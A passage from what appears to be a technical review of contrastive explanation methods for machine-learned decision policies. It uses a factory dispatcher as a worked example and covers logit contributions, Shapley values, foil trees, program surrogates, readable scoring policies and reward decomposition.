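| 0 | −2 | 0 | +2.0 | 3.5 | 0.97 |

In the third row, setup is the main reason for choosing A, but in the second it is not a reason. Accuracy on such a log would not show which row is right. Real features are seldom perfectly correlated, but when they nearly are, a few extra decisions can shift the weights from one row's values towards another's.

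The penalty λ selects a compromise based on the size of the weights, without using any information about the policy. The analyst can check the result by refitting the classifier on random resamples of whole episodes and seeing whether the contributions keep their signs. If the contributions of work and setup keep swapping across resamples, the analyst can report them as a single contribution for "time on the machine". Allouah and colleagues avoided much of the problem by varying the features independently, which an analyst with access to the policy could also do with artificial queues.

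### When the other candidates matter

In the conditional logit, the odds of A over B are exp(2.0), or about 7.4 to 1, whatever else is in the queue. This property, called independence of irrelevant alternatives, is convenient for contrastive explanation because an answer about A and B need not mention C.

It can also be false. McFadden illustrates an objection by the economist Gerard Debreu with people choosing between a bicycle and a pony. Suppose they split evenly, and then a second bicycle is added that differs only in colour. One would expect half of them still to choose the pony and a quarter to choose each bicycle. The formula instead gives each option a third, because it ignores the similarity between the bicycles. McFadden adds that changing the formula's shape does not help if it still depends only on one average score per option and ignores how similar the options are. Wise and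 Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called the property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and proposed a model in which similar options can share their unexplained appeal.

The shopping data seem to contain a failure of this sort. In a separate test, Allouah and colleagues gave one listing a rating 0.1 stars higher than otherwise identical rivals, and GPT-4.1 picked it about 85% of the time. The fitted weights would predict at most 25% if the page held eight listings, as in the main experiment. The gap may arise because the formula gives each listing its own independent noise, even though otherwise identical listings leave little for that noise to represent. It could also arise if the weight on rating grows when nothing else differs.

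For a dispatcher, the rest of the queue may matter for a simpler reason. Suppose job D needed the same setup as B. Refitting the machine once would then serve both jobs, so a good dispatcher might run B ahead of A. In the original queue, the answer to "why A rather than B?" would therefore be that no other job shared B's setup, which no difference between A and B expresses. The analyst can add a feature for this, such as the number of other waiting jobs that share a candidate's setup, but has to think of it first. A policy that scores each candidate without looking at the others cannot behave this way, so it helps to know how the policy works before fitting anything.

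A classifier that compares candidates by their scores cannot prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Explaining Preferences with Shapley Values* (Hu, Chau et al., 2022) allows such cycles by replacing the difference between scores with any function *g*(*a*, *b*) that changes sign when the candidates swap places. The change of sign ensures that the probabilities of preferring A to B and B to A still sum to one. Hu, Chau and colleagues argue that real preferences often contain cycles and that explaining a score would hide them.

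A policy's preferences could also form a cycle. Imagine a dispatcher that compares jobs two at a time and prefers the one that is better on more features. Job X is the shortest, has the second-quickest setup and is the least urgent. Job Y is the most urgent, the second shortest and the slowest to set up. Job Z is the quickest to set up, the second most urgent and the longest. X beats Y on length and setup, Y beats Z on urgency and length, and Z beats X on setup and urgency. Whichever job the dispatcher runs, it would have preferred one foil in a direct comparison.

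If the policy scores each job separately, though, it cannot have cycles within a single queue, so any cycles in the classifier are errors. The simpler model is then preferable. A classifier that takes the two candidates' features side by side, as in the imitation of Decima, may not reverse its preference when the candidates are swapped. An analyst can fix this by running it in both orders and taking half the difference between the two outputs.

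### Nonlinear classifiers and the foil as baseline

A neural network may predict the choices better than a weighted sum, but it has no fixed weights to read. (Short decision trees and additive scores are also nonlinear, but people can read them directly.) A common solution is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. In a classifier, a feature's Shapley value is the change in output when that feature is switched on, averaged over every possible order of switching on the features one at a time.

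It is difficult to decide what "off" means. Most methods replace a missing feature with typical values from the data, and the resulting attribution depends heavily on how they do it. *From Abstract to Actionable* (Xu, Chau and Burden, 2025) gives an example from a model of house prices. For the same 1,360-square-foot house, one standard method attributed −$97,000 to its size and another −$316,000. The first drew replacement values without regard to the house's other features, while the second took them into account. Neither method shows which size the house is being compared with.

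Xu and colleagues instead compare against one real house, as an estate agent would. A feature that is "off" takes its value from that house. In contrastive explanation, the foil already provides such a baseline. For a set *S* of features, the classifier scores a hybrid candidate that takes the features in *S* from the fact and the rest from the foil.

Suppose a nonlinear classifier uses the dispatcher's weights but deducts a further point from any job that needs setup and has less than 3 hours of slack. Neither A nor B meets both conditions, so A still leads by 2.0. Starting from B, the calculation changes slack and setup in both possible orders:

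| Order | Effect of slack | Effect of setup |
|---|---|---|
| Slack first | +1.5 − 1 = +0.5 | +1 + 1 = +2.0 |
| Setup first | +1.5 | +1.0 |
| Average | +1.0 | +1.5 |

Work contributes −0.5 in every order, and the total is again 2.0. But setup is now the main reason for choosing A, whereas in the linear model it was slack. The extra point matters because one hybrid, which combines A's slack with B's need for setup, meets both conditions.

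With the foil as baseline, any feature on which the two candidates agree gets a contribution of zero, as the difference condition requires. If the classifier scores candidates separately, swapping fact and foil reverses the sign of every contribution. For a linear classifier, the method returns the contributions *w*ₖ[*x*ₖ(*a*) − *x*ₖ(*b*)]. The number of hybrids doubles with each additional feature that differs, so an approximation is needed when many features differ.

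Hybrids are also the method's main weakness, because some may describe jobs that could never exist, and the classifier's output for those is unreliable. Xu and colleagues reduce this risk by choosing a comparison house that resembles the original. If a foreman names a very different job as his foil, impossible hybrids become more likely.

When a classifier takes both candidates at once, treating the pair as one long list of features gives slack two attributions, one for A's 2 hours and one for B's 5, and these can change when the candidates swap places. Hu, Chau and colleagues solve this by including or omitting slack for both candidates together. Their method fills in omitted features with typical values rather than the foil's, so it measures how much knowing both jobs' slack changes the prediction. This is slightly different from measuring the effect of replacing the chosen job's slack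 with the foil's.

### What's In My Human Feedback?

All these methods assume that someone has already listed the features. Listing them is easy for jobs with deadlines but difficult for two pieces of text. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find the features automatically. It studies people who compare two answers from a language model and mark the better one. Companies use such judgments to train their models, often without knowing what the judges are rewarding.

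The method first converts each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, of which only about four are active for any one pair. Features can be positive or negative. For example, a feature might be positive when the first answer uses more emojis and negative when the second does.

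Next, a language model looks at five pairs with high values of a feature and describes what distinguishes the answers. A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and Movva and colleagues keep it only if the results correlate significantly with the feature's values. On average, 19.6 of the 32 descriptions passed this test. When the researchers replaced the autoencoder with principal components, a standard way of summarising data, only 4.9 passed.

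Finally, a logistic regression estimates how each feature relates to the judges' choices, holding the difference in length constant. It does include an intercept, but this should be close to zero because the researchers put the two answers in random order. They estimate the effects one feature at a time, which keeps weight from shifting between overlapping features, but the separate effects do not add up to the log-odds as the dispatcher's contributions do. The features do overlap. When the researchers fitted ten leading features together in each of five datasets, 43 of the 50 were significant, but only 34 remained so after they added ten features per dataset from a rival method.

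The method was applied to seven datasets: LMArena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, PKU-SafeRLHF, the Tulu 3 mixture and a collection of Reddit comments ranked by upvotes. On LMArena, where website visitors vote between chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points, the largest effect in that dataset. Headings, lists and bold type raised it by 19 points. Some preferences reversed between datasets. For example, flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF.

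A correct weight can still mislead. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability did 34 points worse, although 75% of the judges described themselves as politically centre or left. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to most of those questions. The explanation "The judges chose this answer because it did not mention the environment" would fit the data but wrongly suggest that the judges objected to the topic itself.

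To test how much of the judges' behaviour the features capture, the researchers fitted all of them together and compared the predictions with those of a reward model, a language model trained on the same choices. They measured both by AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. They report these scores for five of the datasets:

| Dataset | Interpretable features | Full embeddings | Reward model | Features' share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
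|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |

The features average 0.672 and the reward model averages 0.766. The features' score is impressive with about four active per pair, but results vary widely by dataset. On LMArena, the features predict choices nearly as well as the reward model. On HH-RLHF, they do little better than guessing, so an explanation of any single choice there would deserve little trust. The low score seems partly due to subtraction, which discards the question the person asked. When the researchers let the embeddings of the answers interact with those of the question, the score on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674.

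Another check is to compare the active features with the reasons some people in Community Alignment wrote for preferring an answer. In 5,000 such cases, a language model found that at least one active feature matched the written reason 60.4% of the time. Four inactive features picked at random matched 33.3% of the time, so a good part of the agreement comes from descriptions general enough to fit almost anything.

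Movva and colleagues explain people's choices rather than a learned policy's, and they caution that the features may not have caused the choices. But the method needs only two candidates and a record of which one was chosen. Many AI systems write several drafts and keep the one that a reward model scores highest. An analyst could pair each kept draft with a discarded one and run the same steps, using the system's choice in place of the judge's.

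People disagree, which limits how well any model can predict their choices. A system that always picks the highest score has no such noise, so an AUC of 0.672 would be a much weaker result for that system than it is for human judges. The analyst could also remove the headings and bold type from a draft and have the reward model score it again, which is hardly possible with thousands of people who voted months ago.

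## Decision trees, rules and additive scores as explanations

A foreman who doesn't use log-odds may still understand a rule such as "B would have run first if it had had less than 4 hours of slack". Decision trees produce such rules. A tree consists of yes-or-no questions about a case, and each path of answers ends in a leaf that holds a prediction.

### The local foil tree

The approach goes back to van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees*. They wanted shorter explanations of classifiers, since a list of every feature is long and any cut-off is arbitrary. Comparing one ranked list for the fact with another for the foil does not solve this, because a feature can have the same rank in both lists and work in opposite ways. Their method goes through these steps:

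1. Take the classifier's output as the fact. The foil is the class the user names or, failing that, the second most likely class.
2. Collect or generate other cases, have the classifier label them, and give more weight to those that resemble the case in question.
3. Train a tree on these cases to separate the foil class from everything else.
4. Find the fact leaf, where the case in question falls.
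5. Find the foil leaf that has the fewest questions between it and the fact leaf.
6. Discard the questions that the two paths share, merge any that concern the same feature, and report the rest.

For example, suppose a classifier labels a job "standard" and the customer asks why it isn't "rush". The tree might have a rush leaf for jobs with less than 4 hours of slack and a value above €1,000. If the job has 6 hours of slack and is worth €3,000, both conditions may lie between its leaf and the rush leaf, but only slack needs to change because the job already meets the value condition. The reverse question, why a job is "rush" rather than "standard", requires a new tree that identifies standard jobs, and the explanation may use other features.

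The researchers tested the method on three small datasets, covering flower species, diabetes and heart disease, with four kinds of classifier on each. The average explanation had 1.33 conditions, although the datasets had between 4 and 13 features. The trees matched the classifiers' outputs with an average F1 score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. For three of the diabetes classifiers, some explanations had no conditions. This can happen when the tree puts the case in a foil leaf, so its prediction differs from the classifier's.

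The nearest foil leaf may also cover only a few cases or often be wrong. Van der Waa and colleagues suggested searching for a more accurate leaf, even if this made the explanation longer, but they tested only the simple version, without users.

### From classes to candidates

A classifier can label any number of jobs as "rush" or not, but job B waits in only a few queues and then disappears, so a tree cannot learn a class "B". An analyst can instead train the tree on pairs of chosen and rejected jobs to predict whether the first or the second job in a pair was chosen. The fact leaf is then the leaf that contains the difference A − B, and a foil leaf is any leaf that predicts the second job was chosen.

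Suppose the dispatcher's log produces this tree:

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the first job have at least 2 hours less slack? | go to 2 | go to 3 |
| 2. Does the first job need setup when the second does not? | second wins | first wins |
| 3. Does the first job take less time? | first wins | second wins |

A has 3 hours less slack than B and needs no setup, so the tree predicts A. The nearest foil leaf is on the other side of question 2, so the original method would report that B would have won if A had needed setup and B had not, which means changing both jobs. The foil leaf under question 3 is further away in the tree but needs only one change. If B had less than 4 hours of slack, the tree would go to question 3, and B would win because it takes less time. For candidates, it makes more sense to count changes to the jobs than questions in the tree.

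The foreman can learn from this rule how B could have been chosen. If he wants to know how A and B actually differed, the program can report the path to the fact leaf, leaving out any question on which the jobs are equal, as the difference condition requires.

The tree also makes a different prediction when the pair is written as B − A. B does not have less slack, so the tree goes to question 3 and predicts B. Training on both orders does not guarantee consistent predictions, because the tree still splits the pairs one question at a time. The program can run the tree in both orders and explain the choice only if the predictions agree, or it can use a tree that scores each job separately.

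Generating extra cases is also harder. An analyst can change a flower's measurements and run a classifier to get a new label, but a dispatcher labels a job only by choosing it from a queue. The analyst must therefore place each artificial pair in a queue, and the other jobs in that queue may affect the result.

### A surrogate made of programs

A decision tree with three questions is unlikely to describe a policy that plans delivery routes. In *Interpreting Neural Combinatorial Optimization via Evolving Programmatic Bottlenecks*, Duan, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead built a surrogate from short programs to explain POMO and LEHD, two kinds of neural network that build a route one stop at a time. In the travelling salesman problem (TSP), the route must visit every city and return to the start. In the capacitated vehicle routing problem (CVRP), a vehicle with limited capacity must also return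 to a depot between trips.

The surrogate has a bank of programs, each of which scores all the remaining stops. One program from the bank for POMO scores city *i* as

−(distance to *i*) + α × (distance from *i* to its nearest unvisited neighbour)

where α rises from 1.5 to 3.5 during the tour. Suppose city P is 0.10 away and its nearest neighbour is 0.05 from it, while for city Q both distances are twice as long. At the start, P leads by −0.025 to −0.05. By the end, Q would lead by 0.15 to 0.075. The program increasingly favours isolated cities, which would be expensive to come back for.

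A softmax, the same formula as in the conditional logit, turns each program's scores into probabilities *V*ₘ. A router, which is a small neural network, then gives each program a weight *w*ₘ that depends on the current situation. The surrogate's probability for stop *a* is the weighted average:

π_S(*a*) = Σ *w*ₘ *V*ₘ(*a*)

Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original policy π_T, averaged over decisions:

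Σ π_T(*a*) ln[π_T(*a*)/π_S(*a*)]

This is zero when the two policies give every stop the same probability, and large when the surrogate gives little probability to a stop that the original favours. Gradient descent adjusts the router but cannot change program code, so a language model rewrites the programs. For each program, the language model receives the decisions where the program had a large weight, put the wrong stop first and was far from the original policy's probabilities. When progress stalls, the system adds programs for decisions that the whole bank gets wrong and removes redundant programs.

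The results below are for POMO with 100 stops. Agreement is the share of POMO's decisions in which the surrogate ranks the same stop first. Extra length is how much longer the surrogate's own routes are when it always takes its top choice.

| Surrogate | TSP agreement | TSP extra cost | CVRP agreement | CVRP extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 84.7% | 20.05% | 69.2% | 28.63% |
| Mixture of trees | 83.4% | 20.82% | 71.0% | 15.62% |
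| Additive model | 86.5% | 13.69% | 68.6% | 19.38% |
| One program written by Fable 5.1 | 84.6% | 9.04% | 66.2% | 14.43% |
| Program bank | 94.1% | 3.79% | 86.5% | 3.94% |

The tree's 84.7% is only slightly higher than the score for always going to the nearest unvisited city, which matches about 83% of the choices in the good TSP tours that Duan and colleagues analysed. The bank also matches most of the choices that this rule misses, but it disagrees with POMO about six times in a tour of 100 cities and on about one in seven CVRP choices. It cannot explain those choices, just as the linear classifier could not explain why A ran rather than C.

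A small excess in tour length is weaker evidence of a good imitation. When both policies build tours from many starting points and keep the best, the bank's excess tour length on the TSP falls to 0.07%. But different tours can be almost equally long, so this does not show that the policies make the same choices.

For a contrast between stops *a* and *b*, each program contributes

*w*ₘ[*V*ₘ(*a*) − *V*ₘ(*b*)]

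and the contributions add up exactly to π_S(*a*) − π_S(*b*). Suppose one program favours nearby cities, has a weight of 0.6 and gives *a* and *b* probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6. Another favours isolated cities, has a weight of 0.4 and gives them 0.9 and 0.05. The first contributes −0.24 and the second +0.34, so the surrogate prefers *a* by 0.10. The explanation is that *a* was isolated enough to be worth the longer trip.

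The surrogate's answers may not be reliable for every foil. LEHD gives about 95% of the probability to its first choice, 4.5% to its second, and under 0.5% to all the others combined. The language model is therefore instructed to concentrate on the first choice and ignore the bottom of the ranking. If a customer asks why the van did not go to a distant address, the surrogate can still calculate an answer, but its training and agreement score provide little evidence of whether LEHD ranked that address the same way.

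The explanation also doesn't show why the router assigned its weights. A reader can see that the isolation program had a weight of 0.4, but that weight comes from a neural network. Length is another obstacle, since the bank for POMO's TSP policy contains 537 program statements. A version with strict limits has 8 programs and 51 statements, which would be a good trade for most readers even though it raises the extra tour length with many starting points from 0.03% to 0.58%.

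### Scores that are readable from the start

The alternative is to train a policy whose own calculation people can read. Je-Gal and Lee (2026), in *Factorized Scheduling Principle*, did this for systems that repeatedly choose one item, such as the next user to serve on a wireless network. Their policy, FSP, gives each candidate the score

*S*(*x*) = Σ φₖ(*x*ₖ) + Σ ψₖₗ(*x*ₖ, *x*ₗ)

and picks the highest. Each φ is a curve for one feature, and each ψ is a surface for a pair of features whose effects depend on each other. FSP learns these from rewards, with no opaque policy to imitate.

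A contrast is a subtraction, as with linear contributions, except that curves and surfaces replace the fixed weights. Here is an invented version for the dispatcher:

| Part of the score | A minus B | A minus C |
|---|---|---|
| Slack | +1.2 | +0.9 |
| Work | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| Setup | +0.8 | 0 |
| Slack and setup together | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Total | +1.6 | +0.25 |

The linear classifier wrongly predicted C over A. This score correctly predicts A because its slack curve is steep near the deadline, so the step from 3 hours to 2 counts three times as much as the step from 5 to 3. The pair term also contributes to the prediction of A over C. Neither job needs setup, but they differ in slack, which has a slightly larger effect for jobs without setup.

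The split between single features and pairs needs a rule. Without one, part of the slack curve could move into the slack-and-setup surface, which would change the explanation but leave every choice the same. Je-Gal and Lee require each curve to average zero over its feature's range, and each surface to average zero along both of its features. They prove that only one split meets these conditions.

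The first test of FSP used artificial data with a known additive rule. After training with 8 candidates, FSP correctly ordered about 99.4% of pairs in sets of 4 to 32. Since the true rule had the same form as the model, this mainly confirms that the training works. Three harder tests simulated serving wireless users, restocking inventory and clearing a warehouse. The table lists FSP's reward first, then the best result from five neural-network policies. Higher is better.

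| Test | Wireless | Inventory | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training system, 10 items | 0.109 / 0.127 | −0.353 / −0.355 | 0.823 / 0.884 |
| New systems, 5 items | 0.085 / 0.130 | −0.206 / −0.127 | 0.630 / −0.610 |
| New systems, 10 items | 0.103 / 0.119 | −0.412 / −0.429 | 0.738 / 0.696 |
| New systems, 15 items | −0.285 / −0.368 | −0.712 / −0.643 | 0.712 / 0.637 |
| New systems, 20 items | −0.781 / −0.951 | −0.726 / −0.742 | 0.649 / 0.545 |

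On the training system, FSP earned 14% less than the best opaque policy in the wireless task and 7% less in the warehouse task, and did about as well in the inventory task. On new systems, it did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, even though it trained only once, with 10 items, and the neural networks trained separately for each size. One of those eight is doubtful, because the appendix lists −0.722 for the opaque inventory policy with 20 items, which would put that policy just ahead of FSP.

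Some of the opaque policies failed badly on new systems. A deep Q-network, which computes Q-learning's scores with a neural network, earned 0.883 on the warehouse training system and −35.2 on new systems of the same size. The failure was not limited to opaque models, since an additive neural model with readable curves fell from 0.446 to −18.0. Both models take all the items as one long list in a fixed order, so what they learn about the third position depends on which item was there. The Whittle index, an older method, scores each item separately, as FSP does, and dropped only from 0.737 to 0.677. Separate scoring probably explains much of FSP's stability. The comparison does not include a neural network that scores items separately, which would better test how much readability itself reduces performance.

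Like any policy that scores candidates separately, FSP needs an extra feature to account for jobs that share a setup. The number of possible pair terms also grows quickly, from 6 with four features to 1,225 with fifty, which is too many surfaces for anyone to read.

### Programs that choose a rule

*Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) presents ProRL, which produces a policy as a short if-else program. The program uses five measures of the whole workshop, such as the share of machines available, to select one of five standard dispatching rules, rather than scoring jobs itself. In one example, the program calculates a weighted sum of the measures and, if the sum is positive, runs the job with the most work remaining. Otherwise it calculates a second sum to choose between the job with the fewest operations left and the one with the shortest processing time.

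The explanation of why A ran rather than B then has two parts: A had more work remaining, and the state of the workshop had selected the rule that favours more remaining work. The second part may be hard for a foreman to use, because one of the largest weights in the example is on the "shortest operation remaining time balance", which few people could relate to what they see on the shop floor.

On a set of problems with 100 jobs and 20 machines, ProRL's schedules were 1.02% longer than the best known ones, while those from a neural network that chose among the same five rules were 7.06% longer. Neural schedulers that build the schedule directly can do better than ProRL. With 15 jobs and 15 machines, one that samples many complete schedules exceeded the best known length by 6.50%, compared with 9.14% for ProRL. Using readable code therefore didn't lengthen schedules when both policies had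 the same options, but restricting the options to five familiar rules sometimes did. ProRL also trained separately on each problem, so its program for one problem may not work well on another.

### Surrogate or readable policy

A surrogate is the only one of these options that applies when a company cannot replace its opaque dispatcher. The surrogate's explanations can be clear but wrong, because it may choose differently from the dispatcher or make the same choice for different reasons. FSP and ProRL avoid this mismatch because their explanations come from the calculation that made the choice.

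A missing feature also affects the two approaches differently. Suppose nobody recorded which jobs share a setup. If the opaque dispatcher can detect this from other data, a surrogate without the feature will attribute some of the dispatcher's choices to slack or work instead, giving the foreman a false explanation. A readable dispatcher without the feature will never group those jobs. It will waste time refitting the machine, but its explanation that A had less slack will be correct.

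A company can also use the surrogate in place of the original policy. On TSP problems with 500 cities, far more than in POMO's training problems, the program bank's tours were 14.6% shorter than POMO's own. This is a good reason to use the bank, but it doesn't support trusting the bank as an explanation of POMO, since the two must be making different choices. The bank is also easier to correct. On cities arranged in a narrow diagonal band, Duan and colleagues found that none of its programs left any cities to visit on the way back. After they edited the code, its tours went from 24% longer than a strong conventional solver's to 7% longer. Adding the same rule to POMO's output only reduced its excess from 38% to 37%.

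## Comparing the predicted consequences of two choices

Slack, work and setup describe the jobs at the moment of choice. A policy trained on rewards also responds to what tends to happen afterwards, which a comparison of present features can leave out. Suppose another job with the same setup as B arrives every day at noon. If the dispatcher runs A first and B after noon, one refit serves both B and the new job. "A needs no setup" correctly describes a difference between A and B, but the dispatcher delays B to avoid a second refit. Two jobs could even match on every recorded feature and still have very different consequences.

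An explanation can instead compare what would follow from each choice. Of the works that Saulières groups under expected outcomes, 16 use future states and 10 use future rewards.

### Action values

The usual measure of what follows a choice is the action value, the total reward expected after it:

Q_π(*s*, *a*) = E[*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …]

Here the program takes action *a* in situation *s* and then follows its policy π. E is the average over all possible outcomes. With a discount γ of 0.9, a penalty of 10 points four steps ahead lowers the value by 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.6 points. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) contrasts this action value with the state value, which rates a situation without fixing the next action and so cannot distinguish choice A from choice B.

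Q_π forecasts the reward that will follow a choice if the program keeps using its current policy, whereas Q-learning's score forecasts the reward if the program acts as well as it can afterwards. The two are equal for a perfect policy. For a flawed one, Q_π is the more accurate forecast because it includes the policy's later mistakes.

The foreman still cannot tell from the values of A (−19) and B (−22) which rewards the program can expect, or when. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) adds that some programs compare these values directly to choose an action, while in others a separate network chooses and the values only guide its training. For programs of the second kind, splitting up the value explains the signal that trained the policy, which may differ from what the policy learned.

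### Reward decomposition

Many rewards are sums. A factory might deduct points from its dispatcher for late jobs, for wear on the machine and for energy, and normally the program receives only the total. In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, kept the parts separate. Their program learns an action value Q_c for each reward component *c*, and these add up to the ordinary action value. To explain a preference for *a* over *b*, they subtract one component at a time:

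Δ_c = Q_c(*s*, *a*) − Q_c(*s*, *b*)

In a hypothetical case, the dispatcher must choose whether to run A or B first. Running B first would make A late and require an extra refit, while running A first would push B into the afternoon, when electricity is expensive.

| Reward component | Value of running A | Value of running B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lateness | −4 | −10 | +6 |
| Wear | −3 | −5 | +2 |
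| Energy | −12 | −7 | −5 |
| Total | −19 | −22 | +3 |

With three components, the foreman can read the whole table. The computer game Dota 2 has been a test for programs whose reward has more than ten components, and for such cases Juozapaitis and colleagues define a minimal sufficient explanation. It contains the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. If *d* is the sum of the disadvantages, ignoring their minus signs, the set *M* must satisfy

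Σ Δ_c > *d*, summing over the components in *M*

and contain as few components as possible. A program can find it by adding advantages from the largest down until the sum exceeds *d*. For A over B, *d* is 5, and lateness alone contributes 6, so lateness is sufficient and the explanation leaves out wear. The foreman could hear, "Running A first avoided enough lateness to outweigh its higher energy cost."

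If the energy difference were −7, lateness would no longer suffice. Lateness and wear together give 8, so the explanation would need both.

The method also selects disadvantages, to show why the explanation needs every advantage in it. It adds up the selected advantages, subtracts the smallest, and finds the fewest disadvantages whose total exceeds the remainder. In the −7 case, removing wear leaves 6, and the energy disadvantage of 7 exceeds it. In the original case, removing lateness leaves zero, so any disadvantage is enough, and energy is the only one. When *a* is better on every component, Juozapaitis and colleagues say that both sets are empty, although their strict inequality would still require one advantage.

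An advantage can be sufficient to justify a choice without being necessary. If wear contributed +5.9 instead of +2, the explanation would still include only lateness, even though wear alone would also outweigh energy. The explanation also depends on how the designer divides the reward. If two customers each accounted for 3 of the 6 points of lateness, and the designer made each customer a separate component, the explanation would need two components instead of one.

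### Learning components that fit together

Dividing a reward is easy, but dividing an action value requires more care, because every component must refer to the same future. An earlier method, the Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), trains each component towards

*r*_c + γ max Q_c(*s′*, *a′*)

which assumes that the program's next action will be the best one for that component. For the dispatcher, the energy component might assume that B waits for cheap electricity at night, while the lateness component assumes that B runs straight after A. No schedule does both, so the sum is too optimistic. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead find the action *a*⁺ with the highest total value and train every component towards

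*r*_c + γ Q_c(*s′*, *a*⁺)

They prove that the components converge to the correct values when the program stores a separate value for every situation and action. The proof does not cover neural networks, but they also built and tested a neural-network version.

One test used a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold and treasure. In the square directly below the treasure, the HRA program kept moving right into a wall until the run ended. Its components showed that moving up would collect the treasure and end the run, while every other action still appeared to leave time to collect the gold too. Hitting the wall left the program in the same square, so it made the same comparison and moved right again. The researchers' own method learned the best route, and its component values were close to the exact ones, which they could calculate because the grid was small.

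In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the components revealed problems that would have been hard to notice from the total alone. Programs that landed well were responding almost entirely to shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning, such as points for getting closer to the landing pad. The crash penalty hardly affected their choices, even near the ground. HRA also predicted large positive values for components that could only be negative. The researchers traced this to the training algorithm, in which early steps could push a value slightly above zero and later updates then amplified the error.

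*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the approach to actor-critic methods, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates their values. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a language model reads the reward function's code and rewrites it to return the components separately. A developer can partly check the new code by confirming that the components add up to the original reward, but this would not catch a misleading label.

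### When the consequences arrive

An action value can also be split by time. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, predict an outcome separately for each future step. If O_h(*s*, *a*) is the expected reward *h* steps after the choice, then

Q_π(*s*, *a*) = O₀ + γO₁ + γ²O₂ + …

Subtracting B's sequence from A's shows when the two choices start to differ. In the dispatcher example, most of the 5 points of extra energy might fall between 2 and 4 p.m. A foreman who knows the factory has cheap electricity that afternoon could see that the forecast is out of date.

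The outcome can also be an event, coded as 1 if it happens and 0 if not. O_h is then the probability of the event at step *h*. For example, the foreman could see the chance that the machine will be undergoing a refit at noon, which is easier to picture than a number of points.

Ruggeri and colleagues predict averages over all possible futures, and criticise an earlier method for comparing only the most likely future under each policy. Suppose that running B first usually causes no delay, but in one case out of ten a rush order makes the next job 10 hours late. The most likely future has no delay, while the expected delay is 1 hour. But the delay is never exactly 1 hour, so the probability of a long delay would describe this case better than either prediction.

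The method learns from records of what happened after each action, without a simulator. For each record, it adds the observed outcome to its prediction for one fewer step, made from the next situation and the action the policy would take there. This lets it learn about foils the policy would not choose, provided the records include them. If no dispatcher has ever run a job like B before a job like A, the method has little data on that choice.

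A forecast must stop after some number of steps, *H*, and so omits part of the value. If the reward at each step is between −1 and 1, the omitted part is at most γᴴ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the largest possible value is 100, and a 100-step forecast can omit up to 37. A 500-step forecast omits less than 1.

### Embedded self-prediction

A reward component may still be too abstract for the foreman, who thinks in late jobs and refits, not points. An analyst could train a separate model to forecast those, but its forecasts might describe consequences that had no effect on the policy's choice. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, avoid this by making the policy calculate its action values from such forecasts:

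Q(*s*, *a*) = C[F(*s*, *a*)]

F is a list of predicted properties of the future, such as total hours of lateness and energy used. A neural network learns to predict them from features supplied by the designer, and another network, C, combines them into the action value. The predictions and the action values depend on each other, because the predictions are about the policy's future behaviour, which depends on the action values. Training therefore alternates between updating C with the predictions held fixed and updating the predictions on the assumption that the policy will next take the action with the highest current value. Reward decomposition is the special case in which the properties are reward components and C adds them up.

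If C is not a simple sum, the explanation needs a way to divide the difference between two actions. Suppose an invented dispatcher uses

C = −(hours late)² − 2 × (units of energy)

so that each extra hour of lateness costs more than the one before. Running A leads to 1 hour of lateness and 5 units of energy, for a value of −11. Running B leads to 3 hours and 2 units, for a value of −13. A therefore leads by 2.

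Multiplying each difference by how quickly C changes at A favours the wrong choice here, because it assumes that an additional hour of lateness loses as few points at 3 hours as it does at 1. An additional hour loses about 2 points at A, so 2 fewer hours count as +4. The 3 extra units of energy count as −6, and the total is −2, which favours B.

Lin and colleagues use integrated gradients, which average the rate of change along a straight line from the foil to the fact:

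θᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂C/∂Fᵢ dα, evaluated at F(*b*) + α[F(*a*) − F(*b*)]

The rate for lateness goes from −6 at B to −2 at A, with an average of −4. Multiplying this average by the difference of −2 hours gives +8. Energy again contributes −6, so the total is the correct +2. The contributions always add up to the difference in action value, a property Lin and colleagues call soundness. A program can then select a minimal sufficient explanation as before, and lateness alone would again be enough.

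Lin and colleagues tested the method in 2020 on Lunar Lander, on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and on Tug of War, a game they built in StarCraft II. In the first two, over ten training runs each, the explainable policies eventually performed as well as ordinary ones. In Tug of War, a policy with 17 predicted properties won nearly every game. An ordinary network of the same shape also passed its information through 17 numbers, but these had no assigned meaning, and it consistently failed to learn. The researchers also compared the predictions with simulations of what followed each action, and the errors were small by the end of training.

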